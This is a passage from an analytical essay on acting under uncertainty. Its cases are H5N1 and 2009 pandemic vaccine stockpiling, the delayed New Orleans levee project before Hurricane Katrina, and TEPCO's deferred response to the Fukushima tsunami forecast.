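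The size of the British order is harder to judge. Hine accepted the argument that it was insurance against a very severe virus. Suppose, using invented figures, that vaccine for everyone costs £600 million and that officials value each life saved at £1.5 million. The order is then worth its cost if it saves at least 400 lives on average. If a severe pandemic would kill 100,000 people and a late vaccine would save a fifth of them, the order meets that test when the chance of such a pandemic is at least 2%. Ministers knew so little about the virus that they had no good reason to put the chance lower than that.

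This argument is weaker for the last doses than for the first, because doses that nobody takes save no lives. Some people told Hine that a smaller order would have been enough, and that Britain could have bought more later. She replied that this ignored the pressure on manufacturers if the virus had become severe. Her answer is convincing, since other countries would have wanted the same doses, but it supports a large order with a right to cancel more than one without. Judged by what was known at the time, the early order was sound, and its weak points were the missing break clause and the untested assumption about uptake.

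The programme achieved little for its cost, partly because the virus was mild and partly because the vaccine was late. Nobody could have known in May that the virus would stay mild, but the delay was foreseeable and would have been just as long in a severe pandemic. If the virus had been forty times as deadly, it would have killed about 500,000 Americans, and the same vaccinations on the same dates would have prevented about 13,000 of those deaths. More people would have sought vaccination out of fear, but in October there was no more vaccine to give them.

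## Vaccines against H5N1, from 2005 to 2026

Before the 2009 pandemic, governments had spent several years trying to shorten the wait for a vaccine against a different virus, H5N1 bird flu. H5N1 killed six people in Hong Kong in 1997 and returned in 2003. About half of the people with confirmed infections since then have died. Nearly all of them had been in contact with infected animals. The virus has never spread easily between people, so the pandemic that governments have spent two decades preparing for may not come.

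### The first American stockpile

The US health department ordered its first 2 million doses of H5N1 vaccine in 2004. In autumn 2005, it signed larger contracts with Sanofi Pasteur, for $100 million, and Chiron, for $62.5 million. The government then set a target of stockpiling enough vaccine for 20 million people, mainly health workers and others who would have to keep working through a first wave. The stockpile was meant to give partial protection until manufacturers could deliver a vaccine matched to the pandemic strain.

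Nobody yet knew how large a dose of H5N1 vaccine people would need. A seasonal flu vaccine contains 15 micrograms of antigen, the active ingredient, for each strain. Researchers gave 451 healthy adults two injections, 28 days apart, of either a placebo or H5N1 vaccine at doses from 7.5 to 90 micrograms. They could not expose volunteers to the virus, so they judged the vaccine by the antibodies it produced. The usual benchmark is that blood serum still blocks the virus after a forty-fold dilution, a level associated with a lower risk of catching seasonal flu.

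Only the largest dose came close to being useful. About 45% of the people who received two injections of 90 micrograms reached the benchmark, and the Food and Drug Administration licensed Sanofi's vaccine on that basis in April 2007. Each course used 180 micrograms of antigen, 12 times the amount a seasonal vaccine contains for one strain. At that rate, a stockpile that met its target would have given the expected protection to only about 9 million of the 20 million people it was meant to cover.

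The vaccine was also expensive. In late 2006, the department paid about $200 million for 5.3 million more doses, or roughly $75 per person at two doses each. At that price, vaccine for 20 million people would cost $1.5 billion.

Sanofi had based the vaccine on a 2004 virus from Vietnam. By the time the vaccine was licensed, H5N1 had already split into several genetic branches, called clades, and antibodies against one clade often recognise another poorly. The government bought antigen from newer clades as they appeared, but each time it had to guess which clade might start a pandemic.

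Finished vaccine in vials expires within a few years, but in a later government trial, H5N1 antigen stored for up to twelve years still produced an immune response. A stock of antigen can therefore remain usable long after the virus has changed, and officials then have to decide whether to keep an old vaccine that works poorly.

### The virus in 2026

By late November 2026, the United States had confirmed 76 human infections in 13 states since April 2024, according to a European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) update reproduced in Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026). Another passage of the update gives 74, but 76 is consistent with CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026), which counted 75 infections and three deaths on 23 November, two days before Oregon reported one more infection.

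Of the 76 people, 46 had contact with dairy cattle and 24 with outbreaks on poultry farms. Three had contact with other animals, and investigators found no animal source for the other three. Five of the infections occurred in October and November 2026, including that of a dairy worker in Washington State who died. WHO called this the first human death linked to infected cattle, according to *Washington state records fatal bird flu case among dairy workers* (Report, 2026).

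CDC has identified no spread between people in the United States and rates the risk to the public as low. The EU has had no confirmed human case. WHO's Western Pacific region had recorded 487 human cases since 2003, according to a WHO report reproduced by Avian Flu Diary. The report also describes a man with a mild infection whom Chinese border staff identified as he entered from Vietnam. He knew of no contact with infected animals.

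Three deaths among 76 infections is a fatality rate of about 4%, far below the worldwide rate of about half. Part of the gap is probably due to who gets tested, since American investigators test farm workers with sore eyes, while older counts mostly included people ill enough to be in hospital. The clade now in American cattle may also be milder in people. Neither rate reliably predicts how deadly a strain that spread between people would be.

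Waiting for this uncertainty to end would have been a poor plan. Each year without spread among people is mild evidence that H5N1 cannot easily adapt to them, but its move into cattle, discovered in 2024, is evidence against that. Bernanke's argument that uncertainty is a reason to delay only if it will shrink soon applies here. A government that had deferred everything since 2005 would still be waiting, and it might learn the answer only from an outbreak, too late to prepare.

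### What governments can prepare in advance

The alternative to waiting is to do some manufacturing steps before a pandemic and leave the rest. WHO's laboratory network keeps seed viruses made from representative strains, so a manufacturer can start from one that resembles the pandemic virus. Producing them is probably the cheapest stage, because the laboratories make only tiny quantities.

Bulk antigen costs more but leaves a government much better prepared. Manufacturers store it in large containers and fill vials when the government asks. It often comes with an adjuvant, an additive that strengthens the immune response. In 2013, American regulators licensed an H5N1 vaccine from GSK that needed only 3.75 micrograms of antigen per injection because of its adjuvant. The same amount of antigen could therefore supply 24 times as many people as it could with Sanofi's vaccine.

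Manufacturing times from the 2009 pandemic give a rough idea of how much time each stage saves. The table leaves out clinical trials and assumes that the prepared strain is close enough to the pandemic strain to use.

| Ready before the pandemic | Steps left | Weeks to the first filled doses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All | 15 |
| Seed virus from a library | Find growing conditions, grow, test, fill | 9 |
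| Bulk antigen | Fill and release | 2 |
| Filled vials | None | 0 |

These times are for a first batch, and larger quantities take longer. In May 2024, after the virus had appeared in cattle, the US government ordered about 4.8 million finished doses from its bulk stock and expected the work to take months. That October, it gave three manufacturers about $72 million to bring the number of finished doses to 10 million by early 2025. At two doses each, that would cover 5 million people, or about 1.5% of Americans.

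Even vaccine already stored in filled vials takes five or six weeks to protect people, plus the time needed to deliver it. Recipients need two injections, three or four weeks apart, and then about two weeks to build up antibodies.

A government can reserve factory capacity through an advance purchase agreement, which secures its place in the queue even before the strain is known. This avoids the risk of a mismatch between vaccine and virus, but it saves no manufacturing step, so the government still has to wait the full 15 weeks. Reserved capacity is most useful together with a seed library, which shortens that wait.

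Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines could further shorten the wait for a vaccine. They carry genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make the viral protein, so manufacturers don't need to grow the virus. CEPI (2025), an international coalition that funds vaccine development, expects that designers could produce a candidate within hours or days of learning the virus's genetic sequence, which could save months. Nobody has yet tried this in an influenza pandemic. CEPI also has a stake in the claim, because it is paying for a trial of such a vaccine.

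### How well the stored vaccines match

The main objection to storing doses is that the virus will have changed by the time anyone needs them. ECDC's *Vaccination for avian influenza*, written when Aflunov was the only H5 vaccine authorised in the EU, describes that vaccine's viral component as coming from an outdated clade. European regulators authorised an updated vaccine from Seqirus in October 2023. Antibodies from people who received it could neutralise viruses from Finnish fur farms and American cattle, according to Xataka's *España se ha hartado de sacrificar animales*. But scientists have not established what antibody level protects against H5 viruses, or how long protection lasts.

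An animal study by the University of Cambridge and its spin-out company DIOSynVax produced less favourable results for the kind of vaccine governments stockpile. Only about half of the mice and ferrets that received it survived exposure to a mix of variants, according to The News International's *Study reveals AI bird flu vaccine beats stockpiled jab* (2026). All the animals survived when they received the researchers' own vaccine, which was designed with AI to resemble features common to many H5 strains. The company would gain from that comparison, but laboratories in Canada and Italy confirmed the results for the new vaccine. It has not yet been through human trials. If it works in people, a government could store it without guessing the clade, much as it can store Tamiflu without guessing the strain.

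These findings are consistent, since the match depends on which variants researchers test. A recent vaccine may match this year's cattle virus well but a distant relative poorly.

Some researchers had hoped that seasonal flu vaccine could fill the gap. CDC scientists gave it to mice and ferrets before an H5 vaccine, in a study summarised in Avian Flu Diary's *EM&I* (2026). The seasonal vaccine produced no detectable antibodies against H5. Animals that had it first did better in one of three mouse experiments, but not in the other two or in ferrets. The study makes it less likely that cheap seasonal vaccine can replace a specific H5 vaccine, though animals are an imperfect guide to people who have had flu many times.

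### Europe's small purchase and Finland's campaign

In June 2024, the European Commission signed a contract with Seqirus on behalf of 15 countries for 665,000 doses, intended for people such as poultry workers and vets. The contract runs for up to four years and includes an option on another 40 million doses, according to Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Assessment* (2026). At two doses per person, the first order would cover about 330,000 people and the option another 20 million. Vaccinating everyone in the EU would take nearly 900 million doses.

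This contract closely follows the logic of staging. The participating countries bought a small amount for the people at risk now and reserved the right to buy sixty times as much if the threat grew. This avoided storing millions of doses that might expire or no longer match the virus. The weakness is that the option sets a quantity, but the delivery date would matter more in a pandemic. If countries exercised the option only after the virus had begun to spread, the manufacturer would also have orders for a vaccine matched to the new strain, and might have to choose which to make.

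Finland was the first country to use the vaccine in a campaign. The virus had spread through Finnish mink and fox farms in 2023, and in 2024 the country offered the vaccine to fur and poultry workers. Only 8.6% of them took a first dose, and 7.5% took both. Nearly nine in ten of those who started finished, which suggests that the difficulty was persuading people to start.

The workers' reluctance is understandable, since Finland had no human cases and the vaccine's benefit to any one of them was small. Farmers have also been slow to take seasonal flu vaccine. But a government gets much less protection than its order suggests if the intended group will not take the doses. Finland had enough vaccine for its 2024 campaign but too few takers, whereas American planners in 2009 did not have enough for a willing public.

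Most of Europe has not gone as far as Finland. ECDC's *Zoonotic influenza A(H5) vaccination in humans in EU/EEA* (2026), published on 7 October, reports a survey that 27 of 30 countries answered in May. Eight had national recommendations for H5 vaccination, eight were drafting them and 11 had no plans. Five had started vaccinating, though the Netherlands had offered the vaccine only to laboratory staff. Uptake outside laboratories was generally low, and the figures were too incomplete to compare countries. Norway, Spain and Croatia planned to begin within a year.

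The countries also differ on whom to vaccinate. Only Spain limits its recommendation to exposed workers who have an underlying illness. Greece did not answer the survey, but Proto Thema's *Γρίπη πτηνών* reported in November that Greece's public health agency was offering exposed workers free vaccination.

ECDC advised countries to define the objectives of their programmes, test how they would deliver the vaccine, and set triggers based on scenarios. Its own scenarios, which it had published in December 2025, treat H5 vaccination as optional for at-risk groups under present conditions and allow wider use if the threat escalates, according to Zootecnica International's *ECDC publishes new scenario-based framework to guide EU preparedness*. Russell Alexander had asked the American vaccine committee for such a trigger in 1976. The European scenarios partly meet that request, but 11 countries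 had no plan for acting on them.

### The cancelled Moderna award

The United States took its largest recent step on H5 vaccines and reversed it within five months. The health department gave Moderna $176 million in July 2024 to develop an mRNA vaccine against pandemic influenza, and another $590 million in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the second award would have supported a late-stage trial. That award also covered vaccines against other potential pandemic strains.

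The department cancelled the second award in May 2025. A spokesman called mRNA technology under-tested, although hundreds of millions of people had received mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had been hostile to those vaccines for years. The cancellation also ended the government's right to buy pre-pandemic vaccine from Moderna, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS axes Moderna's $590M pandemic bird flu vaccine contract*.

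On the same day, Moderna released the first results from a trial of about 300 people. Axios' *HHS cancels Moderna's $590M bird flu vaccine award* (2025) reported the company's claim of 98% immunity three weeks after the second dose. This figure is based on antibody levels, as the trial did not expose anyone to the virus. It is much higher than the 45% for Sanofi's 2007 vaccine on a similar benchmark, although the trials used different strains and laboratory tests.

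The managers of a staged programme should review new evidence at certain points and decide whether to continue. Here the new evidence was favourable, and the threat had not become smaller. The department could have argued that its existing vaccines were enough, or that the money would do more good elsewhere. That month it had announced $500 million for a universal flu vaccine made with an older technology. A universal vaccine would be a more general defence if it worked, but it was a much more distant prospect than a candidate about to enter its final trials.

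In December 2025, CEPI agreed to pay up to $54.3 million towards the final, Phase 3 trial. In return, Moderna promised to reserve 20% of its H5 pandemic vaccine manufacturing capacity for poorer countries, at affordable prices. The first volunteers received the vaccine in April 2026, according to Moderna (2026), and the company planned to enrol about 4,000 adults in the United States and Britain. The trial measures safety and immune response, so it will not show directly whether the vaccine prevents illness. Regulators would also rely on data from Moderna's seasonal mRNA flu vaccine, which was approved in the United States later that year.

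CEPI's contribution is less than a tenth of the cancelled award, but it goes towards only one trial of one vaccine. The award also covered other strains and gave the American government a right to purchase. The vaccine may still be licensed, but the United States will have no guaranteed priority in buying it unless it negotiates a new agreement.

### Was the money wasted?

Critics of two decades of spending can point to many purchases that went unused. The 2005–07 vaccine was never needed in a pandemic. A different virus caused the 2009 pandemic, and H5N1 doses were useless against it. If H5N1 had spread instead, the early stock would have protected fewer than half of the people who received it. Even among the workers most exposed to H5N1, most have declined a newer vaccine.

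Defenders reply that the spending shortened the lead time for any influenza vaccine. The best evidence comes from 2009. GSK had used H5N1 to develop and test a mock-up of its pandemic vaccine, which European regulators approved in 2008. When H1N1 appeared, the company replaced the strain and kept the adjuvant and the 3.75-microgram dose. This was a quarter of the usual seasonal dose, so each batch of antigen made four times as many injections. The American factories that the government had paid to refit also helped.

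This evidence supports the spending on methods and factories, but does little to support the spending on doses. It also does not show a short lead time, since the first American clinics opened 25 weeks after the first case. In 2010, doctors in Finland and Sweden reported that children and teenagers who had received GSK's vaccine were more likely to develop narcolepsy, a lasting sleep disorder. Trials on the mock-up had been too small to reveal such a rare effect, as the 1976 trials had been for Guillain-Barré syndrome. The risk of rare side effects that trials miss is a strong reason not to vaccinate whole populations against H5N1 in advance.

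The purchases of 2004–05 did help in one way even without a pandemic, by giving researchers vaccine to test. The tests showed that the ordinary dose failed. Without them, officials would have discovered this during an emergency, as their predecessors did in 1976 when single doses of split vaccine failed to protect children. The tests needed only a few million dollars' worth of doses, so this benefit is a much better reason for the first small order than for a stockpile for 20 million people.

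The evidence for the newer stages is mostly indirect. A seed library could save about six weeks. In the CDC researchers' model of the 2009 programme, starting eight weeks earlier would have prevented about four times as many cases. If that model is roughly right, saving six weeks would matter a great deal. But nobody has timed the system from the first human outbreak of H5N1 to the first injection, and the forecasts of the largest time savings come from mRNA vaccine makers and their funders.

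The value of the cancelled $590 million award depends heavily on how severe a future pandemic would be. As a rough calculation, suppose the award would have brought vaccine eight weeks earlier in one future pandemic. If that pandemic resembled 2009, and deaths prevented rose in line with cases, the award would save about 960 more American lives. At $10 million a life, it would be worth its cost if the chance of such a pandemic were above about 6%. If the pandemic were forty times as deadly, with about as many American deaths as in 1918, the award would save 38,500 lives and be worth its cost if the chance were above about 0.15%.

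These thresholds are too low, because other vaccines or other funders might have gained the same eight weeks. If the award had only a one in ten chance of making the difference, the thresholds would rise to about 61% and 1.5%. The award would then be a bad purchase against another mild pandemic, but it could still be a good one against a severe pandemic. If pandemics come once in 33 years on average and one in ten is as deadly as 1918, the chance of a severe one within ten years is about 3%.

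## Sea defences that came too late: New Orleans and Fukushima Daiichi

No H5N1 pandemic has occurred, so the value of the vaccine stockpiles can still only be estimated. Sea defences did face the threat they were built for at New Orleans in August 2005 and at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011, and both times they failed. In each case, engineers already had figures suggesting that the defences were too low, but their organisation wanted a better calculation before changing them.

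### The New Orleans project

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, between the Mississippi River and Lake Pontchartrain, which connects to the Gulf of Mexico. A hurricane can push Gulf water into the lake and over its southern shore into the city. Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of New Orleans in September 1965, and Congress authorised a hurricane protection project in that year's Flood Control Act. The Army Corps of Engineers would design and build it, with the federal government paying 70% of the cost and local bodies the rest. The Corps expected to spend $85 million and finish in about 13 years, according to *Lake Pontchartrain and Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project* (Mittal, 2005), testimony for GAO a month after Hurricane Katrina.

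The Corps designed the defences for a "standard project hurricane", the most severe storm it considered reasonably characteristic of the region. This was roughly a fast-moving Category 3 hurricane, with winds of 111 to 130 miles per hour, and might strike once in 200 to 300 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one such storm in 40 years is between 12% and 18%, so the speed of construction mattered.

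Under the original plan, gated barriers across the channels into the lake would keep the surge out, so the lakefront levees needed to be only 9.3 to 13.5 feet high. The alternative was to leave the channels open and build lakefront levees of 16 to 18.5 feet. In the 1960s, the Corps thought the barriers would be cheaper and quicker to build.

Opponents feared that the barriers would obstruct boats, flood the lake's north shore and damage its ecology. An environmental group sued in 1975, and in December 1977 a federal court stopped work until the Corps produced an adequate environmental assessment. The court soon allowed work on the parts of the project that did not depend on the barriers, but the Corps could not settle the design of some lakefront levees and the city's drainage canals. In August 1982, GAO's *Improved Planning Needed by Corps of Engineers* reported that the project was only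 half finished, four years after its original completion date. By then, the higher levees looked cheaper as well as less harmful, and the Corps adopted them in 1985. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting New Orleans* attributes the change to litigation, economics and local preferences.

| When the Corps made the estimate | Expected completion | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | 1978 | $85 million |
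| 1981 | 2008 | $757 million |
| 2005 | 2015 | $738 million |

Inflation accounts for much of the increase in cost. The lawsuit was only one cause of the delay. In *Decision-Making Chronology for the Lake Pontchartrain & Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project*, a history commissioned by the Corps, the outside specialists Woolley and Shabman (2008) also blame flat federal budgets and local bodies that struggled to find their 30% share. Because the ground was soft, builders also had to let each layer of a levee settle before adding the next. In both 1994 and 2005, the Corps reported that the Chalmette section, east of the city, was 98% complete.

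The Corps was building in stages, but not so that it could learn from each one. The stages even made the design harder to change, because each finished section became a reason to build the next to the same standard.

### New storm estimates and an old design

The Corps could change the design most easily at the start. Betsy's winds and waves showed that the planned walls were too low, and the Corps raised the planned heights by one to two feet before construction was under way. It did not revise them for new storm data after 1968.

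There was plenty of such data. Hurricane Camille, which passed close to New Orleans in 1969, had stronger winds and lower central pressure than the worst storm the Corps had thought possible in 1962. In 1979, the National Weather Service raised its estimates of how severe both the standard storm and the worst case would be in the region. The Corps' New Orleans district kept the old standard storm because it read the 1965 law as fixing the standard, worried about the cost of a change, and wanted the same level of protection throughout the project.

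The ground was also sinking. When surveyors updated the official elevations in the early 1980s, the district decided to keep using those from 1964 because correcting finished sections would be too expensive. This worsened an older mistake, in which engineers had calculated wall heights from local sea level, but builders measured them from a national reference level set in 1929, wrongly assuming the two were the same. By 1993, the district had learned that the sea was about a foot higher than the reference level. A wall built to 14 feet above the reference level therefore stood only about 13 feet above the sea, before any sinking.

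A pilot study in 1993 found that the more severe standard storm would raise the surge by one to two feet on some tracks, but would make little difference under other assumptions. The researchers recommended reassessing the whole project with a new computer model. The district asked for permission to do this in 1994, but then decided to improve the model first because it could not reproduce the surges of known storms. It spent $1–2 million on the improvements between 1995 and 2004. Independent reviewers approved the improved model in 2004, but Katrina struck before the district had made much progress with the reassessment.

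The district had reason to be cautious, because a model that gets past storms wrong is a poor basis for asking Congress to rebuild miles of levee. Local officials did not want a larger project either, and wanted the Corps to finish the existing defences first. When the Corps discussed a study of protection against Category 4 and 5 hurricanes with them in 2002, they replied that the study would take up to seven years and lead to a project that would take decades.

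The district could have warned people that the defences were weaker than promised without knowing the exact heights. In its annual budget documents, it continued to claim that the finished project would protect the city against the standard storm. From 2003, it added a separate note that sinking land might have reduced the protection. Woolley and Shabman found no earlier formal warning to the Corps' headquarters, Congress or the local bodies. They suggest that a warning might have changed decisions about building on low land, pumping capacity and the protection of critical buildings. Such changes could have served as interim measures while the modelling continued.

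### What failed in August 2005

Katrina left more than 1,600 people dead or missing, with over 1,250 confirmed deaths in Louisiana. Direct flood damage in greater New Orleans was nearly $28 billion. When the storm struck, different parts of the hurricane protection project were 60% to 90% complete.

Most of the breaches occurred where water came over the top of levees and floodwalls. But in four places, floodwalls gave way before the water reached the top, according to the Interagency Performance Evaluation Task Force (IPET), the engineering inquiry that the Corps set up after the storm. One breach was on the 17th Street drainage canal, two were on the London Avenue canal, and one was on a shipping canal.

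The drainage canals carry rainwater from the city's pumps to the lake, but a storm surge can run back up them. The Corps preferred gates at the canals' mouths. The Orleans Levee District, its local partner, objected that closed gates would stop the city from pumping out rain during a storm. It wanted higher walls along the canals instead, which would also attract federal money for drainage work it needed. Congress settled the dispute in 1992 by ordering the walls and paying 70% of their cost.

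There was little room beside the canals, so the Corps mostly built I-walls. An I-wall is a thin concrete wall on top of steel sheets driven into the levee, and the soil around the sheets holds it up. After a field test in the 1980s, the Corps concluded that shorter sheets would be strong enough for a surge lasting only hours, and in 1989 it reduced the required depth. In 2005, according to IPET, the rising water pushed the walls outward and opened a gap between them and the soil on the canal side. Water filled the gap and also pressed on the buried part of the walls, which the designers had not allowed for.

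The Los Angeles Times article *Army Corps Admits Design Flaws in New Orleans Levees* reported IPET's draft finding that four major I-wall breaches caused 65% of the flooding in the New Orleans area. The drainage canal walls were already complete, so faster construction would not have prevented their failure. The 65% is a rough measure of the harm due to faulty design rather than delay. It is a share of the flooding and doesn't measure deaths, and some of the same streets would probably have flooded anyway from rain and water coming over other walls.

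Before IPET had done its work, Mittal told Congress that the switch from barriers to higher levees was not believed to have played any role in the breaches. Corps staff had told her that the barriers would have made the flooding worse, because the surge would have gone over them and then over the lower lakefront levees. This is plausible, though the staff were defending their own agency's choice. But the switch did matter indirectly, since without barriers more water could enter the canals and the city depended more heavily on the canal walls.

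Delay and outdated estimates caused some of the remaining harm, but it is difficult to say how much. In May 2005, the Corps noted that several levees had settled and needed raising, but that it lacked money for new contracts. Yet Woolley and Shabman doubt that the project would have prevented much of the flooding even if the Corps had built and maintained it as originally intended. Katrina produced the highest storm surge yet recorded at landfall in North America.

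The I-wall decision also looks different when judged by what was known at the time. Woolley and Shabman found no sign that any engineer believed the shorter sheets were less reliable, or that anyone had considered the two canal decisions together. Choosing walls instead of gates exposed many more miles of wall to the surge, which was a reason for a more cautious design just as the Corps was adopting a cheaper one.

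### The 15.7-metre calculation

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the six reactors of Fukushima Daiichi on Japan's Pacific coast, beginning in the late 1960s. For reactors 1 to 4, it cut a cliff about 35 metres high down to 10 metres above sea level, which made it easier to pump in seawater for cooling. TEPCO designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height measured at a nearby port after the 1960 Chile earthquake. In 2002, it raised its estimate to 5.7 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers.

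That July, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term assessment of earthquakes along the Japan Trench, the deep-sea boundary between two tectonic plates. Its seismologists concluded that a magnitude-8 earthquake of a kind that causes unusually large tsunamis could happen anywhere along the trench, including the stretch off Fukushima, where there was no record of one. They put the chance at about 20% in 30 years for the whole trench and 6% for any particular stretch. The Headquarters later graded its confidence in the location and probability as C, on a scale from A to D.

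In 2006, the nuclear regulator told operators to recheck their plants against stricter earthquake guidelines. TEPCO's engineers thought they would have to take the assessment into account, and in early 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated its consequences for the plant. The subsidiary took a model of the 1896 Meiji Sanriku earthquake, which had caused a disastrous tsunami farther north, and moved it to the sea off Fukushima. The highest calculated water level was 15.7 metres, at the southern end of the site, nearly 6 metres above the ground around reactors 1 to 4.

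The engineers presented the result in June 2008 to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. They estimated that large sea defences would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. On 31 July, Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method before TEPCO acted on the figure. The study would last until about 2012. TEPCO intended to strengthen the plant if the study called for it, but in the meantime it relied on the older method, which gave 6.1 metres after an update in 2009.

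The decision set no date for building anything. The deadline for TEPCO's recheck of the plant slipped from 2009 to 2016. Meanwhile, researchers were studying sand that a tsunami in 869 had carried far inland, and a TEPCO calculation based on that event gave a tsunami height of about 9 metres. This was below the reactors' ground level but well above the company's official figure. TEPCO set up a working group on tsunami defences in August 2010 and reported the 15.7-metre result to the regulator on 7 March 2011.

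### The flood and the missing interim measures

Four days later, a magnitude-9.0 earthquake cut the plant's outside power. The running reactors shut down and emergency diesel generators started. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded the area around reactors 1 to 4, reaching 15.5 metres above sea level in places. It disabled the generators or the switchboards that distributed their power, many of which were in basements. Reactors 1, 2 and 3 lost cooling and melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

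The one generator that still worked stood on the higher ground beside reactor 6, did not need seawater for cooling, and had a dry switchboard. Operators used it to keep reactors 5 and 6 safe. TEPCO could have prepared a similar supply for the other reactors while the engineers' society studied the wave. It could also have fitted watertight doors to the generator and switchboard rooms, and stored mobile generators, pumps, batteries and cables on the 35-metre cliff.

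These measures take much less time to put in place than a sea wall. On 30 March 2011, the regulator ordered every nuclear operator in Japan to obtain emergency power and pumping equipment and practise using it. By early May, it had confirmed that they had done so. Watertight doors and permanent generators take longer, perhaps a year or two, but TEPCO had more than two and a half years between Muto's decision and the tsunami.

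It is less certain that interim measures would have prevented the disaster at Fukushima Daiichi. The water was several metres deep and carried debris, so ordinary doors might have failed. Portable equipment would have had to work quickly at reactor 1, where the fuel began to melt within hours. It would have had a better chance at reactor 3, which kept some cooling for about a day and a half, and at reactor 2, which kept some for about three days. Generator trucks did reach the plant on the first night, but workers spent hours finding an undamaged switchboard and laying heavy cable through the debris. They had just finished when an explosion at reactor 1 damaged the cable. Equipment already on the cliff, with connections ready, might well have saved those hours.

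A rough calculation shows why the study was a better reason to delay the wall than to delay the cheaper measures. Under the seismologists' assessment, the tsunami had a 6% chance of happening within 30 years, or about 0.2% a year. Suppose TEPCO gave that assessment only a one in four chance of being right, and that the tsunami would cost it 13 trillion yen, close to the damages a Tokyo court later awarded. The expected loss from each year without protection was then nearly 7 billion yen. Suppose the wall cost 50 billion yen and the interim measures 5 billion, which are invented prices. A year's expected loss would then be more than the full price of the interim measures but less than a seventh of the price of the wall.

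| | Sea wall | Interim measures |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 50 billion yen | 5 billion yen |
| Average saving from waiting, if the study has a 75% chance of showing no need | 37.5 billion yen | 3.75 billion yen |
| Average loss from a three-year delay, if the measure always works | 20 billion yen | 20 billion yen |
| The same loss, if the measure works half the time | 10 billion yen | 10 billion yen |

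On these figures, waiting three years to build the wall was reasonable, but waiting to install the interim measures was not, even if they had only a 50% chance of working. The loss figure comes from hindsight, but TEPCO knew from Chernobyl that a meltdown could be ruinous. The calculation leaves out the public's losses, and including them would strengthen the case for both the wall and the interim measures. A backup power supply on high ground would also have helped after a fire or an equipment failure, so part of its value did not depend on the tsunami forecast.

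### Onagawa and Tokai

The Onagawa nuclear plant, run by Tohoku Electric, was closer to the earthquake's centre than Fukushima Daiichi and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres. Its reactors shut down safely, and several hundred local people took shelter there. When the company planned the plant in the late 1960s, it estimated that a tsunami would reach only about 3 metres, but it built the plant at a height of 14.8 metres. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice president, had insisted on a large margin because of the coast's history of tsunamis.

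The earthquake lowered the ground at Onagawa by about a metre, leaving the site less than a metre above the tsunami. Some seawater still entered one reactor building through an underground route and disabled two of its generators, but an outside power line kept working. Onagawa's survival supports building high, but it also owed something to luck. The comparison is also a little unfair to TEPCO's managers in 2008, who could not raise a finished plant. TEPCO could have built higher cheaply only at the start, when it chose to cut the cliff down.

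The work at the Tokai Daini plant, south of Fukushima, is closer to what TEPCO could have done in 2008. The plant's operator, Japan Atomic Power, raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres after the local prefecture published a new tsunami estimate. The tsunami there reached about 5.4 metres. Workers had not finished sealing one part of the wall, and the plant lost one of its three generators, but the other two powered the reactor's cooling. Another operator had therefore acted on a disputed forecast within a few years, and even its unfinished work helped. The wave was far smaller than at Fukushima Daiichi, however, so the case does not show that a modest measure would have worked there.

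### Was the forecast firm enough?

Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which reported in July 2012. Kurokawa called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen. The commission found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami above ground level could cut all power at the plant. In its view, the regulator had become too close to the industry to force a change. That October, TEPCO's own reform group conceded that the company could have prepared better. It said managers had feared that new safety measures would encourage lawsuits and opposition to nuclear power.

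The courts have mostly been more lenient. They were deciding legal liability, which requires more than showing that a precaution would have been sensible.

| Date | Court and case | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court, criminal trial of three TEPCO executives | Not guilty |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court, evacuees against the state | State not liable, by three votes to one |
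| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court, shareholders against former executives | Four must pay TEPCO about 13.3 trillion yen |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court, criminal appeal | Acquittals upheld |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court, criminal appeal | Acquittals of the two surviving defendants became final |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court, shareholders' case | Award overturned |

The executives' defenders had solid arguments. The seismologists had little confidence in parts of their own forecast, other experts disagreed with it, and the government's disaster council had not adopted it for its planning. The earthquake also differed from the one in the forecast. It released about 16 times as much energy as a magnitude-8.2 earthquake, roughly the size TEPCO's subsidiary had assumed, and hardly anyone had expected one so large there.

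The shareholders argued that the forecast came from an official government body and that TEPCO's own engineers had taken it seriously. The district court agreed in 2022, holding that the forecast was reliable enough to require action and that watertight doors and seals would probably have prevented the disaster or greatly reduced it. The High Court disagreed about what the executives could have foreseen.

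The rulings also differed because the judges considered different remedies. In the criminal trial, the district court considered whether the executives should have shut the plant until they had protected it, and thought the forecast too weak to require such a drastic step. The Supreme Court majority in the evacuees' case assumed that the state would have ordered a sea wall designed for the calculated wave. That wave was highest at the site's southern end, but the real one also came over the eastern side, so the majority concluded that the wall would probably not have prevented the accident. Justice Mamoru Miura dissented, arguing that the state could have required watertight buildings as well.

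The evidence supports the view that the tsunami forecast was too weak to justify closing the power station but strong enough to justify installing watertight doors. The 2022 shareholder ruling came closest to this view. However, the claim that the doors would have held remains untested.

### Staging without triggers and study without a date

In New Orleans, the Corps built in stages but did not decide in advance what would trigger a review of the design. Hurricane Camille in 1969, the new storm estimates in 1979, the revised elevations in the 1980s and the pilot study in 1993 could each have done so. Woolley and Shabman note that the Corps had no procedure or budget for routinely checking whether a project under construction could still do its job, so the district had to decide each time whether to request a review that would further delay a late project. A rule made in 1965 could have required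 a review whenever the Weather Service revised the storm or a survey found a wall more than a foot too low.

TEPCO had a study under way with an expected end date, but had not decided what defences it would install in response to each possible result, or by when. In July 2008 it could have agreed to install watertight doors and a generator on the cliff by 2010, whatever the engineers' society had concluded by then. The debate over the wall could have continued with those protections in place.

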